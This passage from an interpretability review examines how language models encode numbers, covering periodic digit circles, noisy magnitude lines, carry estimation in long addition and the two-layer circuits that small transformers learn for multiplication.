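where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words together, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. M_ij is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Training gives the words vectors that capture the strongest patterns in the table of these values.

Suppose that for months, M depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that March and May have the same value as August and October. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. The basic patterns (eigenvectors) of any such table are sine and cosine waves around the year. If the values fall off exponentially with distance, the wave with frequency k has a size proportional to

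√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is the distance over which the association fades. Slow waves are the largest, so the months form a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, and for them the theory predicts an open curve, with the faster waves appearing as ripples. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B both matched these predictions well.

The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all the information about which months occur together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also associated with a time of year, and a handful of these words was enough to put the months in order. The transformer that saw only one number at a time may have learned about last digits similarly, from the words around each number.

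It is less clear how far the theory explains periods 2, 5 and 10. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and US states, not the remainders of numbers. Their measure also divides out how common each word is, so the theory can't account for peaks that remain when the numbers are random. It is a better candidate for explaining separable remainders. But if the association between numbers only faded with distance, it would produce a rippled curve ordered by size, with no peak at period 10. A peak there would require the association to rise again at distances of 10, 20 and 30. This is plausible, since round numbers often appear together, but Karkada and colleagues did not measure it.

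The theory also implies that a linear probe can read a number's approximate value from a code made entirely of waves, without any separate direction for magnitude. On an evenly spaced ring of many points, a weighted sum of the ten lowest-frequency sine–cosine pairs recovers about 94% of the variation in position.

### Which earlier evidence holds up

These results limit one conclusion of Zhou and colleagues, who argued that a model needs general pre-training to develop waves for addition. When they trained GPT-2 XL on sums from scratch, it showed no peaks and reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for the pre-trained model. Its wrong answers were often off by one. But every number in their sums was a single token, the setting in which Fu and colleagues found no consistent code. With longer numbers, training on addition alone can be enough to produce the waves.

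Frequency peaks in embeddings are now weak evidence of a usable code by themselves. Štefánik and colleagues found that eight models share the same strongest frequencies, but the models could have picked these up from the same uneven distribution of numbers in text. Their sinusoidal probes are stronger evidence because they identify exact numbers they weren't trained on. The evidence for periodic codes in closed models is weaker still. Zhou and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use them because all of these models' errors were multiples of 10, but a mistake in any digit except the last would also produce such errors.

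There is some evidence that separable remainders help a model learn. Fu and colleagues trained two of their language models further on six- and nine-digit sums. The one first trained on normal text improved much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers, although both had peaks. But the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from normal text, so remainders may be only part of the reason.

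The same objection doesn't apply to experiments that change a model's activations, because they don't infer a code from its spectrum. When Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of GPT-2 XL's layers, the errors changed as the waves' proposed roles predict. The helix patching by Kantamneni and Tegmark shows that the fitted circles affect GPT-J's addition. The digit changes by Levy and Geva and the shifted sums of Feucht and colleagues are also still causal evidence, though only for the two Llama models they tested.

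Feucht and colleagues also give an example of a visible shape that plays no part in the calculation. Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle, but at the position where it produces the answer, probes could not reliably find that circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs in layer 18.

Even a well-suited representation may not be enough for a model to learn addition as a general rule. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) found that models which added almost perfectly at their training lengths failed abruptly on longer numbers. They examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but did not eliminate the abrupt failure. They conclude that neither favourable representations nor carefully targeted training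 data are sufficient.

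## Whether a single magnitude is precise enough for exact sums

With a magnitude code, a transformer could add numbers without the extra steps of the Clock and Pizza algorithms, because attention and the residual stream already add vectors. But to give an exact answer, the total would have to be within half a unit of the right number, and the linear probes described earlier rarely came that close.

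### Adding along a line in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this method on GPT-J's vectors. They took the vectors for 0 to 99 after the first layer, kept the 50 directions of greatest variation, and fitted a line to the numbers' values, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the positions of two numbers on this line and counted the sum as correct if the nearest position belonged to the right answer. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

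A rough calculation shows how such a good fit can give such poor sums. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a variance of about 833, and an R² of 0.997 leaves 0.3% of it unexplained. The typical errors are therefore

error of one number ≈ √(0.003 × 833) ≈ 1.6

error of a sum ≈ √2 × 1.6 ≈ 2.2

if the errors of the two numbers are unrelated. If they also follow a bell curve, the total falls within half a unit of the truth about 18% of the time. (The answers' own positions are scattered too, which would lower the figure slightly.) To be right 80% of the time, the line would need an R² above 0.9999. A wider range makes matters worse. With numbers up to 999 and the same R², a sum would typically be off by 22, and fewer than 2% of sums would be exact.

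This is weaker evidence against magnitude codes in general. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the test preliminary, and it covers one line in one layer of one model. The errors are also fixed offsets from the line rather than random noise, because GPT-J produces the same vector each time it reads the same number in the same prompt. A different direction could have smaller offsets. As with Cacioli's 26 numbers, some direction almost certainly fits all hundred numbers exactly, though it might rely on differences so small that other information in the vector would obscure them.

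Training can also make a code for rough size more precise. The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch reached 94.4% accuracy without waves that encode remainders. If we again assume that errors follow a bell curve, this accuracy requires a typical error of about a quarter of a unit. Nobody has shown that this network stored its numbers along a single line, but the result suggests that exact sums over a short range are possible without separate remainders.

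### The margin on a circle

If GPT-J's circle with T = 10 were as noisy as the line, with 0.3% of the variation unexplained, the angle of one number would typically be off by about 2.2° and the angle of a sum by about 3.1°. Adjacent last digits are 36° apart, so the sum's angle can be off by up to 18° before the digit changes, almost six times the typical error. The margin is wider than on the line because the circle has only ten positions to distinguish, while the line has a hundred.

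| What the network reads | Typical error of a sum | Largest harmless error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line alone | 2.2 units | 0.5 units | 18% |
| The circle with T = 10 (last digit only) | 3.1° | 18° | Nearly 100% |
| The line, once the last digit is known | 2.2 units | 5 units | 97% |

In the last row, the line is only needed to distinguish numbers ten apart, such as 85, 95 and 105, so the same noisy magnitude that failed on its own is almost always precise enough. These results are calculated rather than measured, because Kantamneni and Tegmark did not repeat their test with the circles.

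Levy and Geva make a similar argument for separate digits. When a number is stored as a position on a line, a 1% error is enough to turn 120 into 121, but that error is too small to change a digit stored on its own circle. A later step can then move each digit back to the nearest exact position, so small errors don't have to build up.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles for this reason, as a built-in form of error correction. They compare this to people preferring decimal digits to slide rules, which represent numbers as lengths. Part of the protection comes from several circles carrying overlapping information. If noise leaves the value on the T = 10 circle halfway between 5 and 6, the T = 2 or T = 5 circle can show which is correct. The model needs few circles for this, because the number of waves that McCracken and colleagues found necessary grows only with the logarithm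 of the range.

No experiment has tested whether redundancy explains why models learn circles. The training experiments in the previous section give some reason to doubt it, because transformers developed separable remainders while learning to predict ordinary web text, where few predictions depend on an accurate sum.

The small circles provide a check on one another only for the last digit, so mistakes of ten should still be more common than mistakes of one.

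### What the wrong answers look like

A noisy magnitude leads to answers close to the correct sum, while a model with a separate code for each digit would tend to get one digit wrong, regardless of its place value.

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals up to 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. Their example is 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, where a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834.

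The 80% figure is weak evidence by itself, because near misses usually have one wrong digit too. Nine out of ten answers that are off by one differ from the correct answer only in the last digit. The wrong digit was often in the tens or hundreds place, which is stronger evidence. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made too few errors on sums this short, so Levy and Geva gave it longer lists (the paper mentions both 15 and 20 numbers). Most of its errors were again multiples of 10.

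Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency in sums of two numbers. Wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J, 87% for Google's PaLM 2 and 73% for Phi-2. The GPT-2 XL trained from scratch made off-by-one errors instead, which supports the link between how a model encodes numbers and the errors it makes, although the models also differ in size and training.

Forgotten carries could also leave answers 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark's check on GPT-J, described earlier, makes them unlikely to be the main cause. The check was a chi-squared test, which shows whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. GPT-J got 19.5% of its 10,000 sums wrong, and more than half of those wrong answers were numbers. Several hundred of these were 10 too low, so the test would probably have detected a strong effect of carrying. Forgotten carries could still have caused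 a few of the errors.

Errors that are multiples of 10 are therefore evidence against a magnitude used alone, but they do not show which alternative is correct, because digit circles, a helix and ten separate units for each digit could all produce them.

Errors can also arise after the model has encoded the numbers. Kadlčík and colleagues examined models' mistakes in adding two numbers below 500. A number that their sinusoidal probe had misread was involved in 1% to 8% of the mistakes in three Llama 3 models and 21% to 41% in three OLMo 2 models. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread only the number 4 in that range. That number appeared in about 0.4% of the problems but 4.6% of the errors, so a poorly encoded number seems to make mistakes more likely. But most of the Llama models' errors must have another source, such as noise in the later computation.

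Near misses and round errors can also occur together. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a string. Past the length at which a model stopped counting reliably, its answers were often off by one to five, but others were off by a round amount close to 100 or 50. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 errors, and its last digit stayed correct to the end of the tested range. It was also often exactly 100 short when it had to write the count in words or as spaced digits, so the error probably did not come from writing the final number. But the task was counting, not addition, and Gemini 3.7 Flash reasons in text before it answers, so the error may have occurred in that reasoning. The result doesn't show how the model stores the hundreds or the last digit.

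Longer calculations bring further kinds of error. For example, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) models failures at carries in long sums, and *Close enough?* reports column-dependent mistakes in multiplication.

### What a coarse magnitude can still do

Many tasks do not need the exact number. Yuchi and colleagues describe the magnitude they found in Mistral 7B as noisy but available to the next layer's attention, which could use it as a "number sense".

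A model comparing two numbers can copy its answer from the prompt, so it does not have to produce a value itself. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* shows this in Qwen2.5 7B, using prompts that ask for the larger of two numbers. The researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10. If those activations had supplied the value of the answer, the model would have output 60. It output 3, so the activations encoded which position held the larger number, and the model then read the number from that position. In many cases, replacing the coordinate along a single direction was enough to change the choice. One attention head brings the first number's magnitude to the second number's position, where the two magnitudes lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Neurons in the next two stages compare them, first within limited ranges and then over the whole range.

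The two numbers in these tests were always at least ten apart. A line as noisy as the one in GPT-J could separate such pairs easily, so we can't tell from the result how Qwen distinguishes 57 from 58. Levy and Geva tested closer pairs in Llama 3 8B, using numbers up to 999 that differed in only one digit. If Llama placed numbers on a line, pairs that differ in the last digit should be by far the hardest to distinguish, since they are less than ten apart, and pairs that differ in the hundreds digit should be the easiest.

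| Digit that differs | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|
| Last digit | 6% |
| Tens | 3% |
| Hundreds | 8% |

The pairs furthest apart had the most errors, which a magnitude alone cannot explain. Llama may compare digits for pairs like these, and may still use a magnitude for others. The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits while Llama's keeps these numbers whole.

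In exact addition, a coarse magnitude can narrow the sum to a small range, and remainders can then identify the exact number within it, as in the last row of the earlier table. Zhou and colleagues saw signs of this in their fine-tuned GPT-2 XL when they converted the residual stream into an answer after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was seldom exact but often within 10 of the correct sum, and later layers made it exact.

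A magnitude can be precise enough for one step of an exact calculation if that step has few possible results. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that Qwen3 4B estimates each carry in a long sum as a continuous quantity and then rounds it. When three numbers are added, each carry can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the estimate only has to distinguish those three values.

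## Adding numbers of many digits

A ten-digit number takes up several tokens, so no single vector has to hold all of it. A model can write a long sum piece by piece, and each piece is a short addition like those in the earlier sections, except that it may need a carry from columns the model has not yet written.

Let a_i and b_i be the two numbers' digits in column i, counted from the right. The answer's digit in that column is

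c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry_i) mod 10

and the column passes a carry of 1 to the left if a_i + b_i + carry_i is 10 or more. For three-digit tokens grouped from the right, a_i and b_i are whole tokens and 1,000 replaces 10.

People usually start adding at the rightmost column, where there is no incoming carry. Language models write the answer from the left, so they begin with the digit that depends on the most columns. In 77778 + 22222 = 100000, for example, the leading 1 depends on a carry that starts in the ones column and passes through every other column.

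| Column | Sum of the digits | Carry in | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 2 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last carry becomes the leading 1. If the 8 were a 7, the answer would be 99999, so a model has to take the units column into account to get even the first digit right.

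A column whose digits add up to 9 passes on any carry it receives. With random digits, this happens in one column in ten, and in four particular columns at once in one sum in 10,000. With three-digit tokens, most of the carries stay inside a token. Grouped from the right, 77778 + 22222 becomes 77·778 + 22·222, and only one carry crosses from one token to the next. Only one pair of random three-digit tokens in 1,000 adds up to 999 and so passes on a carry it receives. But the model has to work out the carries inside a token in a single forward pass.

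### Small transformers trained to add

Researchers first studied carries in small networks that did only arithmetic. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads on sums of two five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. During training, the error for each digit of the answer fell along its own curve, which suggested that the network learned the columns fairly independently. The trained network began useful computation only at the equals sign, and it calculated each digit of the answer just before writing it.

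For a digit in the middle of the answer, one head supplied the sum of that column. A second indicated whether the next column to the right produced a carry, added up to 9, or did neither, and a third indicated whether the column after that produced a carry. Quirke and Barez suggest that the feed-forward layer looks up the digit from the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, although they did not test this step. In sums without carries, removing the first head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

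This method computes each digit of the answer from its own column and the two columns to its right. It can solve 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column that adds up to 9, but it was unreliable on sums like 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two such columns.

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, traced how two-layer networks carry when adding three-digit numbers. These networks produced all the digits of the answer at once. The first layer added the digits in each column and sorted the sums into those below 10 and those of 10 or more, with sums of 9 partly separated from the rest. Attention in the second layer then determined which columns would receive a carry, and the last feed-forward layer added it. When Kruthoff removed that feed-forward layer, digits that needed no carry were still correct at least 89% of the time. In sums whose only carry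 went into the hundreds, the hundreds digit was correct 14% of the time and one too low in the other 86%. In one network, removing about 86 neurons from this layer stopped it from carrying altogether.

Transformers can be trained to avoid the failure on long carries. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 models, nearly all with two to four layers, and altered 60% of the training problems to make long carries and other hard cases more common. Twenty-nine of the models, including some that worked with 13-digit numbers, made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems.

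From these models they derived an exact method that works from left to right. It gives each column one of three values:

- 0 if its digits add up to 8 or less, so it cannot pass on a carry
- 1 if they add up to 10 or more, so it must
- U, for uncertain, if they add up to 9

A column marked U takes the value of the column to its right. For 77778 + 22222, the values from left to right are U, U, U, U, 1, so all four U's become 1.

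Quirke and colleagues found the parts this method needs in every accurate model that could add. In one five-digit model, they kept only the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, and the model retained 94% of its original accuracy. When they kept 48 random components instead, accuracy fell to zero. Different models used different heads for the same task, and several heads often provided the same carry, so removing one usually had little effect on accuracy.

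### Separate neurons for each digit

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found partly separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, although three-digit tokens don't require a model to treat the digits separately.

They selected feed-forward neurons whose activations distinguished digit pairs in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2 in the units. They tested each set by activation patching. For example, they copied the units neurons' activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578. If these neurons determine only the last digit, the answer should change to 573. The table shows how often the model's top answer became the intended number.

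| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the intended digit changed, the other two usually stayed the same, which is good evidence that the columns are partly separate. But the sets were large, together including about 60% of the neurons in each relevant layer of Llama 3 8B. Swapping the units neurons in that model also moved about 30 percentage points of probability to numbers with at least one digit that was in neither answer, which the account doesn't predict.

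The result fits Levy and Geva's proposal that each decimal digit has its own circle. It also suggests that the bag of heuristics could be organised by digit position. In Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results in the units set and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds set. However, they looked at only a small sample of neurons and judged the patterns by eye.

The selected neurons do not seem to handle carries. Baeumel and colleagues copied the activations of the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the copied activations changed the last digit without adding a carry to the tens. Another part of the network may handle carries, but the researchers had selected the neurons using only sums without carries, so they may have missed some that respond to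 carries.

The pattern was different in Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. When the model was about to write the first of three digits, most neurons in the later layers distinguished between digit pairs in the hundreds column. A large set of neurons did the same for the tens column in only about four layers, and no large set did so for the units. The model seemed to be preparing the digit it was about to write and briefly checking the next column.

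### Looking one column ahead

Earlier in 2025, *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) had proposed that language models add by this kind of rule. The model estimates a carry using only the sum of the next column to the right. With two numbers, this is enough unless that column adds up to 9, in which case the model has to guess.

When Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B were about to generate the first digit of a three-digit answer, probes identified the last digit less than 24% of the time at every layer. They identified the middle digit more often. The researchers also measured how often the models got the first digit right on several types of problems, using 100 problems of each type.

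| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 100% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 81% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 86% |

The errors occur where the rule predicts, but less often than they would if the models were purely guessing. A model that always guessed "no carry" would get all of the fourth type right and all of the third type wrong. Both models scored well above 50% on both types, so they must get some information from the units column.

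Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4% of sums, close to the 97.5% for Mistral and 98.0% for Gemma when the prompt included one worked example. They assume that every column sum from 0 to 18 is equally likely. But with random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs 10% of the time, so a model that guessed in those cases would reach only 95%, which is another sign that the models do slightly better than the rule.

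The rule works less well when there are more numbers, because carries can be larger. In a sum of four numbers, a carry can range from 0 to 3, and in 30% of cases the next column alone does not determine it. Accuracy on the first digit fell to 81% for Mistral and 91% for Gemma. But the models also got only 66% and 73% of the last digits right, and the last digit never depends on a carry. Limited lookahead therefore explains only part of the difficulty. The models also added columns incorrectly, or earlier wrong digits caused later errors.

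Llama 3 8B writes a three-digit answer as one token, and it got the first digit right at least 99% of the time for every type of sum in the table. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit numbers, which need two tokens each, the weakness appeared between the tokens. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, the carry starts in the tens column, passes through the hundreds column, which adds up to 9, and changes the last digit of the first token. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply in such sums but stayed high when the carry started in the hundreds column. Three-digit tokens seem to help the model with carries inside a token, but not with carries that start beyond the first digit of the next token.

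All of these are older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether larger models look further ahead.

### A carry as a noisy quantity

Wen and colleagues propose a different explanation for the same kind of mistake. In their account, the model estimates how much the columns to the right add up to, then rounds that estimate down to get the carry. If the estimate is slightly off, the carry can be wrong by one. *The Shape of Addition* calls this the "noisy quantization model", and *Close enough?* later tested it on multiplication.

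The quantity to estimate is the "carry potential":

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, r₂ that of the column after it, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. If the estimate differs from Φ by a random error with standard deviation σ, mistakes should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when Φ is halfway between two.

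Wen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3 4B, which reads and writes single digits. They started the model's reply with the problem and an equals sign, so it had to write the answer immediately. They stopped it at the first wrong digit. Mistakes did cluster around whole-number values of Φ, and a curve with σ of about 0.05 accounted for 80% of the variation in the error rate. At the answer's fifth digit, which they examined most closely, 93% of the mistakes were off by one. As with the line in GPT-J, this "noise" varies between problems, not between runs of the same problem.

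The estimated noise, σ, grew to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers would give a wrong carry about 5% of the time. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B showed similar patterns, with σ of about 0.05 and 0.07.

Probes on the last layer's vectors could usually recover both the column's own sum and the carry, even in a set of problems where the model got half the digits wrong. When Wen and colleagues used these two readings to correct the model's digits, 86.7% were right, about the same as without correction. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing its column sum with the true one raised it only to 90.5%. The carry therefore seems to be the main source of error in sums of three long numbers.

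The noise account also explains why lookahead appears so short. Each column counts for a tenth as much as the one to its left. With three numbers, the second column to the right can change Φ by up to 0.27, but the third can change it by at most 0.027, which is less than the typical error. The account also fits the examples in the table of first digits, where the two hard sums have potentials closer to 1 (1.01 and 0.98) than the two easy ones (0.55 and 1.15). The potential is exactly 1 for the top column of 77778 + 22222 and 0.9999 for that of 77777 + 22222, a difference too small to detect when the estimate has an error of 0.05.

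The two accounts make different predictions for some sums. In both 251 + 141 and 256 + 142, the tens digits add up to 9 and there is no carry. If the model considered only the tens column, the two sums would be equally hard. If it estimated the potential Φ with σ = 0.05, it would get the first digit wrong about 5% of the time in sums like 251 + 141, where Φ is 0.92, and about 34% of the time in sums like 256 + 142, where Φ is 0.98. Grouping Mistral's and Gemma's mistakes by the units digits of the numbers being added would show which account is more accurate.

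### A flag or a continuous value

A model could represent a carry as a discrete flag, either "carry" or "no carry", or as a continuous quantity like Φ. The small trained networks seem closer to the discrete flag. In the models of Quirke and colleagues, the vectors for columns marked 0, 1 and U form three separate clusters. The researchers also gradually moved the input of the step that adds the carry from its "no carry" value to its "carry" value. The digit in the answer switched at a threshold instead of changing gradually.

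That threshold is limited evidence for a flag, because a model that rounds a continuous estimate also switches at a threshold. Before rounding, problems with Φ = 1.1 and Φ = 1.5 should look different inside the network if it stores an estimate, but the same if it stores a flag, because the carry is 1 in both.

In Qwen3 4B, Wen and colleagues found that the positions of vectors with the same column sum vary smoothly with Φ, even between values of Φ that give the same carry. When the model makes a mistake, the vector usually lies in a gap between the clusters for neighbouring digits.

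These vectors come from the last layer, however, where the model is about to choose a digit. A vector between the clusters for 4 and 5 may only mean that the two digits have similar scores, which could also happen if the model had a flag but was unsure of its value. Wen and colleagues pushed vectors from the average for one carry towards the average for the next, and the digit changed from 4 to 5. Problems with Φ near a whole number needed a smaller push. But at this layer, moving from the average for answer 4 to the average for answer 5 should change the digit whatever code the model uses. Shifting the estimate in an earlier layer would be a better test. Probes found little information about the column sum or the carry until around layer 24 of 36, which suggests where to try.

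Training may turn the continuous form into separate groups. Wen and colleagues also examined two of Quirke and colleagues' small adders. In one that was not fully trained, the vectors formed continuous bridges between the digits, and mistakes clustered around whole-number values of Φ, as in Qwen. In a fully trained one, the digits formed more isolated groups. A rough estimate of the carry is good enough for most sums, so training with few long carries does little to improve it. The small adders trained on many long carries and learned to handle them exactly. Two networks are not enough to establish this explanation, and it is not yet known whether extra practice with long carries would have the same effect on a language model.

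### In one pass, in written steps or with a calculator

In all these experiments, the model had to write the answer immediately, with one forward pass per token, and small errors accumulated over long answers. Qwen3 4B got about 86% of the digits right in sums of three ten-digit numbers but only 28% of the complete answers. Gemma 3 4B got 32% of the complete answers right on the same task. Qwen3 8B reached 56% with twelve-digit numbers.

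Addition is easier for a model that writes out its working. It can start with the units of 77778 + 22222, write that 8 + 2 makes 0 with 1 to carry, and move left. Each step needs only two digits and the carry just written, so the model never has to look ahead. The written carry is a token, either 0 or 1, so a slightly inaccurate estimate in one column doesn't affect the next. The model can still copy a digit wrongly or lose track of the column, and both mistakes become more likely with longer numbers.

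A model that uses a calculator or a short program only has to copy the numbers correctly and report the result. *Close enough?* notes that commercial models have become better at arithmetic and often use such tools for larger calculations, but it doesn't measure how accurate the models are with or without these tools.

The largest model in these experiments is Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, and none of the studies compares the three settings. We therefore can't infer from their results how often the leading models of late 2026 get long sums right in any of these settings. Conversely, a correct long sum from a chatbot that can write out its working or call a calculator is weak evidence of how the underlying model represents numbers.

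## Multiplying numbers of many digits

In long addition, each column contains one pair of digits. In long multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. If we count digits from the right, starting at 0, then 36 has a₀ = 6 and a₁ = 3. The product of a_i and b_j, called a partial product, belongs in column i + j, so column k collects

s_k = Σ a_i b_j, over all pairs with i + j = k

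Adding the carry from the right gives the column's running total, which determines both the digit to write and the next carry:

t_k = s_k + carry_k

c_k = t_k mod 10, and carry_{k+1} = t_k ÷ 10, rounded down

For 36 × 59 = 2124, this gives:

| Column | Partial products | Sum | Carry in | Running total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6 × 9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| Tens | 3 × 9 and 6 × 5 | 57 | 5 | 62 | 2 |
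| Hundreds | 3 × 5 | 15 | 6 | 21 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The middle columns have the most digit pairs. Multiplying two four-digit numbers puts four pairs in the thousands column, and the six pairs to their right affect it through carries. The carries are also larger than in addition. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but 9999 × 9999 carries 35 out of the thousands column.

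### What each code would have to do

None of the three codes makes it easy to multiply numbers of many digits. A network with a separate unit for every number would need a table with an entry for each pair of numbers. The table would have 100 entries for single digits and 100 million for numbers up to 9,999.

Adding two vectors adds the numbers they represent if those numbers are evenly spaced along a line, and multiplies them if the spacing is logarithmic, since log 36 + log 59 = log 2124. Slide rules multiply this way too, with limited precision. Telling 2124 from 2123 requires a result accurate to about 0.02%, but the logarithmic direction that Yuchi and colleagues found in Mistral 7B had a median error of 2.3%.

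On the circle with T = 10, adding the angles of 6 and 9 gives the angle of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. The last digit of 6 × 9 is 4, which is at 144°. To reach that angle, the network would have to multiply the angle of 6, 216°, by 9, which gives 1,944°, or five full turns plus 144°. One number would therefore have to scale the other's angle. This may be one reason the helix fitted GPT-J less well when the model multiplied by 1.5.

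Adding angles does multiply numbers in one setting, arithmetic modulo a prime. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines small transformers that do this kind of multiplication. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every non-zero remainder is a power of 3, and two remainders can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵ = 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The networks learn these exponents, place them on circles and add them. Earlier researchers had found a confusing mix of all frequencies in such networks because they had arranged the numbers by size. The method doesn't work for decimal digits, because no number has powers that run through all the non-zero last digits. The powers of 3, for example, end only in 1, 3, 9 and 7.

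### How a two-layer transformer learned to multiply

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with four attention heads per layer from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The networks read and wrote every number with the units digit first, so no digit depended on a carry from a position they had not yet reached.

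The researchers compared two ways of training. Ordinary training used only the problem and the answer. Implicit chain of thought training also included written working at first. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48, then 360, then the running sum 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The network trained this way solved 100% of new problems without writing any steps. The network with ordinary training solved about 1%, as did a larger one with 12 layers.

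Bai and colleagues conclude that size does not help, but they also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% after fine-tuning. Size or earlier training may therefore help more than their comparison suggests.

Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the answer's two lowest digits and its highest one, and later the hundreds digit, but it never learned the four digits in between. The researchers changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on the scores for each answer digit. In the successful network, the scores for each answer digit changed with the input digits it depends on. In the ordinarily trained network, the scores for the middle digits did not respond properly to changes in the lower input digits. A linear probe could also read the running total much more accurately from the successful network.

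The successful network collects partial products in two stages. While it reads the problem, each head in the first layer attends to a pair of digits, one from each number, and stores the result at the current position. When the network writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer retrieve the information they need from those positions. The hundreds digit, for example, requires a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The network has stored information about a₂ and b₀ at the position of b₀, and about the other two pairs at the position of b₂. For the carry, it also retrieves the pairs of the tens column from the position of the units digit it has just written.

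Strictly speaking, the first layer's heads do not multiply the digits. A head that gives a share α of its attention to one digit and the rest to the other outputs approximately

α A_i + (1 − α) B_j

where A_i and B_j are vectors for the two digits. The 100 possible outputs form what mathematicians call a Minkowski sum. They fall into ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster is a smaller copy of the whole arrangement, with one point for each value of the second digit. The position identifies the pair 6 and 9, but a later part of the network has to turn it into 54. Bai and colleagues did not trace that step.

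Just before the output, the ten digits lie at the corners of a prism with two parallel pentagons, one for the even digits and one for the odd. The even digits run 0, 4, 8, 2, 6 around their pentagon, and each digit faces the one that differs from it by 5. This shape comes from circles with periods T = 5 and T = 2. A formula with a constant and waves of period 2, 5 and 10 fitted the final vectors with a median R² of 0.99 and the embeddings with 0.84. The 0.84 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a formula with six terms would fit ten random values with an average R² of about 0.56. The network that failed had no obvious pattern.

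Bai and colleagues then tried to improve ordinary training. At each answer digit, they compared a weighted sum of the output of two second-layer heads with the running total t_k, and added the error to the usual training loss. With this extra loss and no written working, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy. It learned the outer digits first and worked inwards, and its attention formed a similar two-stage pattern. The extra loss trains the network to represent t_k as a magnitude along one direction, with values up to 350, though the network may use other information to determine the exact digit.

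### Which digits go wrong

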